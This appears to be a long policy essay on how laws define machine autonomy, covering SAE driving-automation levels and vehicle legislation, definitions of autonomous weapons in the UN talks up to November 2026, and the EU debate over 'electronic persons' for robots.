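The levels describe how driving is divided between a person and a system, not how skilled or safe the system is. A slow shuttle on a fixed university campus route can be level 4, while a car that steers itself across a continent is level 2 if someone has to watch the road. The level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, so one car can be at level 3 in a traffic jam and at level 1 ten minutes later. Automatic emergency braking intervenes only for a moment, so it does not raise a car above level 0.

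The roles are those the designers expect people to play. A driver who reads a book with cruise control on neglects the role of driver but still has it. This makes the levels difficult to use in a rule. SAE acknowledges that the information needed to assign a level "cannot be empirically derived". An inspector can measure how well a car stays in its lane, but whether the feature is level 2 or level 3 depends on what the manufacturer designed it for and told the user to do.

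### The scale in law and policy

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration introduced its own five-level scale in 2013. It replaced this with SAE's J3016 scale in the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of 2016, which the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking credits with making J3016 the de facto global standard. The policy was non-binding guidance. Its most important distinction was between levels 2 and 3, because the agency addressed most of its advice on testing and safety to makers of systems at level 3 or above.

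California's regulations use the scale to define an autonomous vehicle as one that can operate at level 3, 4 or 5. A company therefore needs a permit to test a level 3 car on the state's roads, but not to test a level 2 car. But because the manufacturer determines the level, it can avoid the permit requirement by keeping a human driver responsible for watching the road, even if the car rarely needs one.

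The influence of the SAE scale on German law is harder to establish. Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow what it calls "highly" and "fully" automated driving. A person who switches on such a function is still legally the driver. The driver may turn away from the road, but must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay when the system requests it or when the function obviously can no longer work as intended. This is close to level 3, although the statute does not number levels. A 2021 law allows vehicles without a driver in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" can deactivate them, which corresponds roughly to level 4. German researchers were working on the subject before SAE published anything, and J3016's references include a report by Tom Gasser and others on the legal consequences of automation. Germany might well have passed much the same laws without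 the SAE scale.

International rules have now reached the same boundary. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The proposal that GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises applies to systems that perform the entire dynamic driving task. Under it, manufacturers must:

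- run a safety management system;
- test on computers, on tracks and on real roads;
- present a documented case that the system can perform the whole task safely; and
- monitor and report on their vehicles after sale.

A parallel regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185, covers the same subject. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reports that the forum also amended about ninety older regulations so that they would still make sense for vehicles without a driver's controls, and that the markets that endorsed the new rules include Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

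The phrase "dynamic driving task" comes from SAE's vocabulary, and a system that performs all of it is by definition at level 3 or above. The regulators therefore needed only the boundary between levels 2 and 3, not all six levels, to decide which vehicles the rules cover.

China comes closest to legislating by level. Its industry ministry has issued a mandatory safety standard for systems at levels 3 and 4, in force from July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that it "clarifies safety boundaries for different levels". A separate mandatory standard covers level 2. Under the standard for levels 3 and 4, a system at either level must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. The ministry checks this by assessing the company, reviewing its safety case and running confirmatory tests.

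### The British threshold

In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend legal reforms, began a joint review of automated vehicles at the government's request. The government's questions included who the "driver" of such a vehicle is and how to divide civil and criminal responsibility when a person and a system share control. The commissions published three consultation papers before reporting in 2022.

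The commissions wanted a legal threshold mainly because drivers were already misunderstanding the technology. People who over-rely on driver support create serious risks, and the people the commissions consulted repeatedly asked for a clear boundary between features that assist a driver and features that drive without anybody watching. SAE's six levels do not supply that boundary until someone specifies which level changes the driver's legal position. SAE had declined to do so, describing its levels as "technical rather than legal".

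Someone must also have the authority to apply a threshold. The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed that a public authority decide, before a vehicle goes on the road, whether a feature is self-driving. The commissions adopted several of SAE's terms, including "dynamic driving task" and "operational design domain", but did not use its numbered levels to assign responsibility.

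The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains the resulting test. A vehicle passes if its makers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally" using that feature. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in. The government applies the test to the places and circumstances in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself.

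The government must separately publish a statement of principles on how safe automated vehicles need to be. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard quoted in *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an overview by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers. An authorisation must also specify how a person switches the feature on and off, where it may operate, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge".

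The UK Parliament created this last role for someone who is neither driver nor passenger. A user-in-charge sits where they could take control while the feature is driving, but is not controlling the vehicle. With some exceptions, they commit no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. For other purposes they count as the driver, so they must still be fit to drive and make sure the car is insured. Some vehicles will need no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator will oversee their journeys instead.

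Responsibility for the driving itself passes to the company that obtained the authorisation. The Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* explains that this company would face regulatory sanctions if anything went wrong. The scheme is not yet fully in operation, and Carrilho (2026) reports that the government is aiming for 2027, after further regulations.

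Britain's self-driving test sets a slightly different threshold from SAE's level 3. SAE expects a fallback-ready user to notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension component, even if the system gives no alert. Under the British test, nobody should have to monitor the vehicle, so a feature that is safe only if its occupant notices such failures would have trouble passing. A feature could therefore meet SAE's definition of level 3 and still not be authorised in Britain.

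The British test also gives less weight to the manufacturer's word when a company claims too much, because the government has to be satisfied that the vehicle can do what the company intends. But the test still relies on that word when a company claims too little. A vehicle that its makers intend only to assist a driver does not meet the first half of the test, so its driver would be liable however well the vehicle could drive itself. California's permit scheme has the same weakness.

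### A crash after a request to take over

Suppose Anna is reading in the driving seat while her car drives itself along a motorway. Heavy rain begins, which the system was not built to handle, and an alarm signals her to take over. She does not look up in time, and the car hits another vehicle and injures its driver.

If the feature is level 3, Anna was the fallback-ready user and failed to do what the designers expected of her. If it is level 4, she was a passenger, and the system should have stopped the car without her. J3016 defines only these roles, so the level alone does not determine whether she committed an offence or who pays the injured driver.

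A country whose law resembles level 3 needs other rules to decide who is responsible for a crash. In Germany Anna would still be the driver, and a prosecutor would ask whether she took over without undue delay. But the injured driver's claim would not depend on whether she did, because German law made the keeper of a car liable for injuries the car causes, without proof of fault, long before anyone defined levels of driving automation.

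In Britain the outcome depends on when the crash happens. This kind of alert, called a "transition demand", gives Anna a set period to take over. If the car crashes within that period, the system is still driving, so she commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven, and the regulator investigates the company instead. After that period she loses this protection and can be prosecuted much as a driver could. But by then the car should be carrying out a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, such as stopping, and the regulator would also ask the company why that failed. If Anna grabs the wheel before the collision, she is driving, and ordinary law mostly applies.

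If the driver is injured while the car is driving itself, the car's insurer compensates them directly and nobody has to prove fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

Britain's answer is more definite because Parliament attached consequences to each role and fixed the moment at which one role becomes another, not because its categories are finer than SAE's. Another legislature could attach the same consequences to level 3, provided a public authority rather than the manufacturer decided which features qualified. Both approaches need to distinguish having to watch the road from being free to look away. This distinction concerns what people have to do, so a lawmaker can draw it without taking a view on whether the car is an agent.

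### Handovers and half-levels

Anna's case also shows why many engineers distrust level 3. She may stop paying attention but must take over at short notice, probably when driving has just become difficult. SAE requires only that the takeover request come early enough for "a typical person to respond appropriately". In a simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control, even though nothing urgent was happening. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule on automated lane-keeping, normally gives the occupant at least ten seconds before the car may begin to stop by itself, which would be ample for most of those drivers but not for the slowest.

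This is an objection to building level 3 cars more than to defining level 3, since a definition can accurately describe a bad division of work. But putting that division on a numbered scale, between a level that carmakers already sell and one they hope to sell, makes it look like the natural next product.

Carmakers also have commercial reasons to hesitate. The market analysis company S&P Global reports from conversations with manufacturers that many have level 3 systems that could work at up to 130 km/h, but some will not sell them while national regulators leave liability unclear. They can instead sell a car with level 2 features and upgrade its software later. A manufacturer may therefore choose a level for the liability that comes with it, in which case the level is a poor guide to what the technology can do.

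SAE is partly responsible for the idea that the levels form a ladder of progress. Its early summary, SAE International's *Automated Driving*, described a "step-wise progression through the levels", though SAE has also said that they imply no particular order of market introduction. The numbers would suggest a progression anyway. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that Chinese companies advertised "L2.9 smart driving". J3016 has nothing between level 2, where the driver has to watch the road, and level 3, where the driver does not. Buyers who take 2.9 to mean "almost 3" may conclude that it is almost safe to stop watching the road.

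City News Service reports that a Changan car in driver-assistance mode hit a broken-down lorry on an expressway in Jiangxi in October 2025, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and official investigators named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the main causes. One crash cannot show that a label was to blame, and City News Service does not report which advertisements the driver had seen. It adds that carmakers used to escape blame after such accidents by arguing that the feature was only an assistant. Under the new standards, they will bear some legal responsibility at levels 3 and 4.

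SAE has tried to make the boundary between levels 2 and 3 more visible. A chart from SAE International (2021) groups levels 0 to 2 as "driver support features" and levels 3 to 5 as "automated driving features", and describes the duties of the person in the driver's seat in plain words. The 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) has new short descriptions of the levels. Level 2 requires "continual driver supervision", while level 3 requires a person to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction. A standards retailer lists the edition with a date of 20 September and cautions that it is not a safety standard.

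The scale has drawn enough criticism that a journal article, *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), is devoted to its history and shortcomings. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the chair of the committee responsible for J3016 defended it as comprehensive and coherent. The chair conceded that J3016 is a convention that "could be other than it is", but said that critics would lack the language for their argument without it. This is a convincing argument for a shared vocabulary, and the British experience supports it, but it is a weaker argument for the numbers, which lawyers in Britain managed without. Several scales for AI agents have nevertheless copied the numbered format, although some military advisers already doubted that levels of autonomy were useful.

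### What drivers infer from a name

Most people learn what a car can do from its seller rather than from J3016. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund, published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five level 2 systems. The drivers were given only the names, without brands or descriptions. Of those asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's system, 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33 per cent or less for each of the other four names. Six per cent thought a nap would be acceptable with Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

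All five systems required the driver to keep watching the road. One of them, General Motors' Super Cruise, let drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera checked where they were looking. Autopilot did not allow this, yet more people thought it would be safe to let go of the wheel with Autopilot than with Super Cruise. The survey is good evidence that a name affects what people expect, but weaker evidence about how they drive, because owners also have manuals, warnings and experience of the car. Some respondents may also have recognised the name Autopilot and answered from what they had heard about Tesla.

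California's Department of Motor Vehicles alleged in an administrative case that, from 2021, Tesla had misled customers by advertising its driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and by stating that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found against Tesla. The department adopted those findings on 16 December 2025, according to its statement in SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case*.

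The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave the company 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing, and had already begun calling the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The Los Angeles Times' *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the department declared itself satisfied and suspended neither licence.

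Tesla sued in the same month to reverse the order and regain the use of both names. The company argued in a filing, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". This is a reasonable point about what buyers could have known, but the survey suggests that such warnings may not be enough, because they have to overcome an expectation that the name has already created.

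The levels gave the department a convenient way to explain that Tesla had sold a level 2 system under names that suggested a higher level. The department hardly needed them, because California already prohibited misleading advertising, and the claim that a driver need take no action was false when the driver had to supervise the car constantly.

Private claims have had mixed results, and they too depended on other questions. In 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay $240 million. A jury can therefore find a designer partly at fault even if the design makes the human the driver throughout, as at level 2. In a class action by buyers over "Full Self-Driving", a federal appeals court decertified the class because there was no proof that all its members had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware, according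 to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

Britain intends to regulate the terms companies use for vehicles before anyone is misled. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, companies may not use certain designated terms unless they are referring to an authorised automated vehicle. A prosecutor would then have to show only that a company used a listed term for an unauthorised vehicle, and would not need to prove the vehicle's SAE level or what each buyer had understood.

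## Defining autonomous weapons

Laws on self-driving cars depend heavily on whether a person has to watch the road, while most governments classify weapons by who chooses the target. A soldier who fires a guided missile at a tank has chosen the tank, however much software steers the missile. In an autonomous weapon, as usually defined, software chooses the target after a person has switched the weapon on. But official definitions differ so much that two governments could both promise never to build autonomous weapons and mean quite different machines.

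### Three definitions applied to three weapons

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The system is still autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. It is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. *So just what is a killer robot* describes the 2012 wording as the most common definition.

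The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses a similar test. Its 2021 position defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After someone activates it, it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC accepts that this makes some mines rudimentary autonomous weapons.

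The British definition was much stricter. The Ministry of Defence's 2017 publication on unmanned aircraft required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and to choose a course of action from several alternatives without depending on human oversight, although people might still oversee it. A machine that followed pre-programmed rules in response to its sensors was only "automated".

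Three weapons bring out the differences:

- The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, is a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it detects an approaching missile, assesses the threat and fires, because the crew would have only seconds to approve each burst.
- A loitering munition circles over an area until its sensors find something that matches a stored profile, such as a type of armoured vehicle, and then dives into it.
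- A hypothetical machine receives an order to stop the enemy from crossing a river before dawn, and works out for itself whether to attack the bridge, jam radios or wait.

The gun and the munition both meet the American and ICRC definitions because nobody approves the individual target. They do not meet the British definition because they follow rules that their programmers wrote. The hypothetical machine meets all three definitions, provided it can open fire without human approval.

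| Definition | Gun in automatic mode | Loitering munition | Machine that interprets intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department | Autonomous, under supervision | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| ICRC | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| British doctrine of 2017 | Automated | Automated | Autonomous |

These classifications depend on how the weapon is set up. Many loitering munitions send video to an operator who picks the target, which makes them semi-autonomous under the US definition, but the same model may also have an autonomous mode.

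The British definition was stricter than the others and also used a different criterion. If the hypothetical machine devised the whole plan but a lock prevented it from firing until an officer had approved each target, it could still count as autonomous in the British sense, because it would understand the order and decide how to carry it out. Under the Pentagon and ICRC definitions, it would not be an autonomous weapon. Those definitions concern who performs two functions, which an inspector can check by observing what happens between activation and firing. The British definition required a judgement about whether a machine understands, which philosophers dispute even for devices as simple as a thermostat.

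A policy can define autonomous weapons broadly and still exempt some of them from its strictest requirements. Under the US directive, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and before the armed forces receive it. But the directive exempts supervised systems that protect a ship or base with people on it from sudden attack, as long as they fire only at objects. The gun is therefore an autonomous weapon that needs no senior review, while the loitering munition needs one. Because the Pentagon wrote the exceptions separately, it could adopt a definition that covered weapons it already had.

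### Britain's definition and the House of Lords

The Ministry of Defence had said that Britain possessed no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Under its own definition, this ruled out only machines that nobody knew how to build, so the ministry could still buy weapons that the Pentagon would call autonomous.

In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called Britain's definition "clearly out of step with the definitions used by most other governments". The committee thought this limited the country's part in international debates, weakened its claim to moral leadership, and made an agreed international definition harder to reach. It recommended that the government convene military and AI experts and bring the wording into line with other countries' within eight months.

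The government replied that June that the ministry had no plans to change the definition. It later changed its approach, but did not adopt the committee's solution. In a 2022 policy paper, the ministry said there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This wording covers both the gun and the loitering munition, and nobody has to decide whether either one understands an order. A second Lords committee, which examined AI in weapons in 2023, found that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon and urged it to adopt one. The government declined because it worried that a narrow definition would soon be out of date and could hinder international talks.

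The ministry had dropped its definition, which covered almost nothing, and had not adopted another. Having no definition is easier to defend, because the 2022 policy puts a duty on people whatever the weapon is called. But the ministry decides how much human involvement is "context-appropriate", so an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken the rule.

Britain's definition was an extreme case of a common problem. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard (2022) examined about a dozen definitions from states and international organisations. They found that the definitions emphasise different features, which they group under four headings: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control, and the purpose of the weapon. Governments that start from different features see different legal and ethical problems,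 which makes it hard for them to agree on rules.

In 2018, China listed five characteristics of the autonomous weapons that concerned it, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, that it kills regardless of the target, and that it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. No army would want such weapons, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, so a state could support a ban on them without giving up anything.

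Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition is meant to be neutral between supporters and opponents of a ban, and takes much from Floridi and Sanders' account of artificial agents. Under it, an autonomous weapon can change its internal states in pursuit of a goal without another agent's direct intervention, and may also be able to change its own rules. A weapon can be autonomous whether or not a person supervises it, so the definition leaves open how much human control a weapon needs. A state that owns such weapons may still have political reasons to prefer a definition that excludes them.

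### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department abandon scales that rank machines by autonomy. Its task force had reviewed the many scales that researchers had developed, often with the department's money. The best known had ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts and ignores the human. The board concluded that such scales were not much help to designers.

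The board thought the scales directed attention to the computer, while commanders care about how well people and computers achieve something together. The scales also imply that a vehicle has one level of autonomy for an entire mission, although the level can change along the way. A surveillance drone may take off by itself, follow a route that an operator keeps adjusting, and then fly home unaided after losing its radio link. A single number for that flight would be either wrong or an average of no use in deciding what to build. The board added that no machine or soldier is fully autonomous, since people supervise all of them to some degree.

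It proposed a framework in which designers divide particular decisions between people and machines and examine the division in three ways. First, they consider what the mission commander, the section leader and the person operating the vehicle or its sensors each need to decide. Second, they consider how the division should change over time, because the right division during a routine flight may be wrong when an engine fails. Third, they consider what the design sacrifices. For instance, a route planner that finds the most efficient path under expected conditions may cope badly with unexpected ones.

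SAE's levels of driving automation avoid some of these criticisms because they describe how a person and a system share the driving, and they apply to a feature only while it is in use. But they still use one number to summarize how several tasks are divided.

Four months after the board's report, the Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, which sorts weapons into semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous ones. This need not be read as a rejection of the board's advice, because the two documents served different purposes. Categories are too coarse for an engineer, who has to know who does what at each moment of a mission, but an official deciding which weapons need a senior review needs only a single threshold.

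### Control by people instead of autonomy in weapons

Campaigners also avoided grading machines by calling for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the Future of Life Institute's *Six experts explain the killer robots debate* credits to Richard Moyes of the British disarmament group Article 36. A rule requiring such control applies to an army's conduct, whatever kind of agent its weapons are. The phrase was popular partly because it had no exact definition.

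In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define meaningful human control. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people control an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. They extended this theory to machines with two conditions.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition at a column of armoured vehicles, and one crew climbs out to surrender. The commander has a decisive reason not to attack that crew. If the munition cannot recognise the surrender and nobody can call it off, it fails the tracking condition, even though a human launched it.

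The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may legitimately blame them for its effects. An army would fail this condition if the engineers knew a munition's weaknesses but not where it would be used, while the officers who used it had never learned of those weaknesses.

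Both conditions concern the human's agency, and neither requires a person to approve every shot. A ship's gun might satisfy both if a trained officer switches it on only when no aircraft with people on board are nearby. But an operator who has ten seconds to press "approve" and no means of checking the target may satisfy neither.

Machines shape human reasons, which is a problem for the tracking condition. Soltanzadeh, who defines agency as impact, objects that the condition rests on theories of action by Anscombe and Joseph Raz that treat tools as mere instruments. A commander's reasons for attacking depend on what the sensors detect and how the software presents it. If the machine has largely produced a reason, its acting on that reason is weak evidence that the commander is in control. Soltanzadeh's doubts about tracing joint decisions to an individual also apply to the tracing condition.

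A defender can reply that the conditions are sound and that this case fails to meet them. The account was designed to distinguish being present from having meaningful control, and an operator who accepts every recommendation is only present. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, including van den Hoven, have since derived requirements for designers from the account. One is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, which would prevent an army from blaming an operator who had ten seconds to decide. Tracing requires at least one person who understood enough to answer for the result, but not a sole author, and commanders have always relied on scouts and maps that might mislead them.

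The reply succeeds where the commander can check the machine's report against another source. If the software is the only source, even a careful officer can do little more than trust it, and the objection stands. The conditions include no measure of how much dependence is too much. An army could get some evidence by inserting false targets into exercises and counting how many its officers reject.

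The objection matters in practice because a definition based on selecting and engaging targets does not cover software that only advises. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that Israel has reportedly used AI decision-support systems to inform targeting in Gaza, and that the draft definition in the UN talks would not cover such systems. Under that definition, no autonomous weapon is involved because a person formally chooses each target, although the software may have had more influence than that person on who was attacked.

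### The definition in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

For years the treaty's parties made some progress without a definition. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) concluded in 2023 that states must not deploy autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law, and that they should limit the targets, duration and scope of autonomous weapons' operations. Later that year the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026),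 which meant writing the contents of an agreement without saying whether it would be a treaty.

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, produced successive drafts. GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) defined an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition still covered a weapon if an operator had set the parameters of the target, or if someone could use it without killing anyone.

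The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. Paragraph 25 applies to any set of weapons and other components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening. The set must also be able to do this "in a way that results in loss of life". The paragraph does not mention understanding or intent. Britain had once insisted on including both, but it welcomed the report.

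Before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group had understood the paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the decisive question is what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on its designed purpose or primary function. The ship's gun is probably included under this test because it could shoot down an aircraft with a crew, although a test of purpose might have excluded it because its makers designed it to destroy missiles. A state that wanted to exclude the gun could still point to the words about loss of life.

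The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group. A particular enemy formation that personnel have identified is a specific group. If they have specified only a type of vehicle and the weapon determines which ones to attack, the weapon falls under the definition. The definition therefore covers the loitering munition that searches for armoured vehicles. The US directive similarly classes weapons as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a specific group of targets.

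In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, the legal scholar Aurel Sari finds the final wording, "operating together", less clear than it looks and looser than the earlier "functionally integrated". Under the drafts, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the unit that finds a target and the unit that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. Sari adds that the emphasis on capability might extend the definition to equipment merely because it could contribute to an attack, and states might then have to submit that equipment to the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva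 Conventions requires for new weapons. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

Agreement on paragraph 25 came with concessions elsewhere in the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. The final report no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. The report kept the requirement of human control and judgement, although The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States had sought flexibility on how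 people exercise that judgement.

Türkiye joined the consensus, but with reservations that would greatly weaken the text. It called the definition descriptive, denied that the references to control created any new legal standard, and said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The United States praised the definition at a meeting the following week (transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), but wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies. Russia said at the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Austria replied that another mandate for discussion alone would solve nothing.

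By then the dispute had mostly moved from defining autonomous weapons to deciding which ones to ban. Supporters of a treaty do not want to ban everything that paragraph 25 covers. The ICRC (2026) called the draft paragraph "workable and principled", but it proposes to prohibit only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The gun and the loitering munition both meet the definition, but a treaty like this would probably allow them under conditions if they attacked only missiles and vehicles. It would prohibit a similar munition that hunted for individual soldiers. Because this boundary depends on the target, a more exact account of autonomy would not help to locate it.

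### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons, with 163 states in support. The parties to the convention then met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference open negotiations on binding rules, according to Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of such rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

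The proposal failed. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the military powers that opposed it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes a compromise under which the expert group will continue in 2027 and 2028. The group is to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures.

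The parties did not agree on whether the instrument will be binding, and the group is to recommend in 2028 whether it should be. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from formally reviewing the convention and its existing protocols. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

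Supporters of a treaty could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. India, South Korea and South Africa had warned in September against dividing the work between forums, and South Korea stressed the need to include all the major states. If the countries that build most of these weapons did not join, a treaty could fail to cover most of the weapons it defines, even if it used paragraph 25 word for word.

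## The proposal for electronic persons and the liability rules adopted instead

Governments define autonomous weapons to restrict what people do with them, but in February 2017 the European Parliament considered making the most autonomous civilian robots themselves pay for the damage they cause. The reasoning was that if a robot is more than a tool, perhaps it should be liable itself.

### The reasoning of the 2017 resolution

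The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a resolution, so its members were asking the European Commission to propose legislation and changed no law themselves. They adopted it by 396 votes to 123. The preamble contains the argument about liability:

1. Some robots can learn from experience and take "quasi-independent decisions", which makes them more and more like agents.
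2. A robot's autonomy is its ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of external control or influence. This autonomy is purely technological and comes in degrees.
3. The more autonomous robots are, the less one can regard them as simple tools in the hands of a maker, owner or user.
4. When a robot decides for itself, the traditional rules may not identify anyone who has to pay for the damage.
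5. Autonomy therefore raises the question of whether robots fit an existing legal category or need a new one.

Parliament asked the Commission to study six options, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for makers and owners who paid into such a fund. The sixth was to give at least the most sophisticated robots, "in the long run", the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

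The argument has a gap after the third step. An employee is not a tool either, yet the employer usually pays when an employee injures somebody through carelessness at work. The fourth step is also weaker than it looks because, according to the same preamble, makers, operators, owners and users could be strictly liable (liable without proof of fault). Under a strict rule, someone can be made to pay even if nobody could have foreseen what the robot would do.

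In the paragraph on how to share out liability, Parliament held that the greater a robot's autonomy and the longer its training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. It added that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human. In another paragraph, Parliament treated greater autonomy as a reason to consider holding the robot itself responsible, so autonomy alone cannot have settled who should be responsible.

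The definition in the second step also drew criticism. In *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), a legal scholar objects that even the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, could count as "taking decisions". She also asks how a robot can be free of external influence if somebody had to build it.

### The experts' letter and Parliament's change of position

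In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, the law lecturer Nevejans asked people to sign a letter that would "fight against this drift". More than 150 experts from 14 countries had signed by April 2018, and RENFORCE Blog counted 257 signatories that June. The signatories called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018).

The signatories denied that self-learning robots make it impossible to hold humans liable, and attributed that belief to science fiction. They also argued that no existing model of legal personality suits a robot. Treating robots like human beings might give them rights, which the signatories thought would contradict the European Convention on Human Rights. They said the company model does not fit because it requires people who direct the company. Their most practical objection, which MIT Technology Review's *Europeans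 are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) singled out, was that personhood would let manufacturers avoid liability.

The Commission had meanwhile consulted its own expert group on liability for new technologies, which reported in November 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. The group found that harm from even fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks that existing persons, human or corporate, have created. Where it cannot, the group preferred new laws directed at individuals over a new category of person.

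Parliament came round to this view in October 2020, less than four years after asking whether autonomy might make a robot liable. It asked the Commission for a regulation on AI liability and considered legal personality unnecessary because what AI systems do is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". Its draft made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury, and made other operators liable if they were at fault. Neither group could escape liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously.

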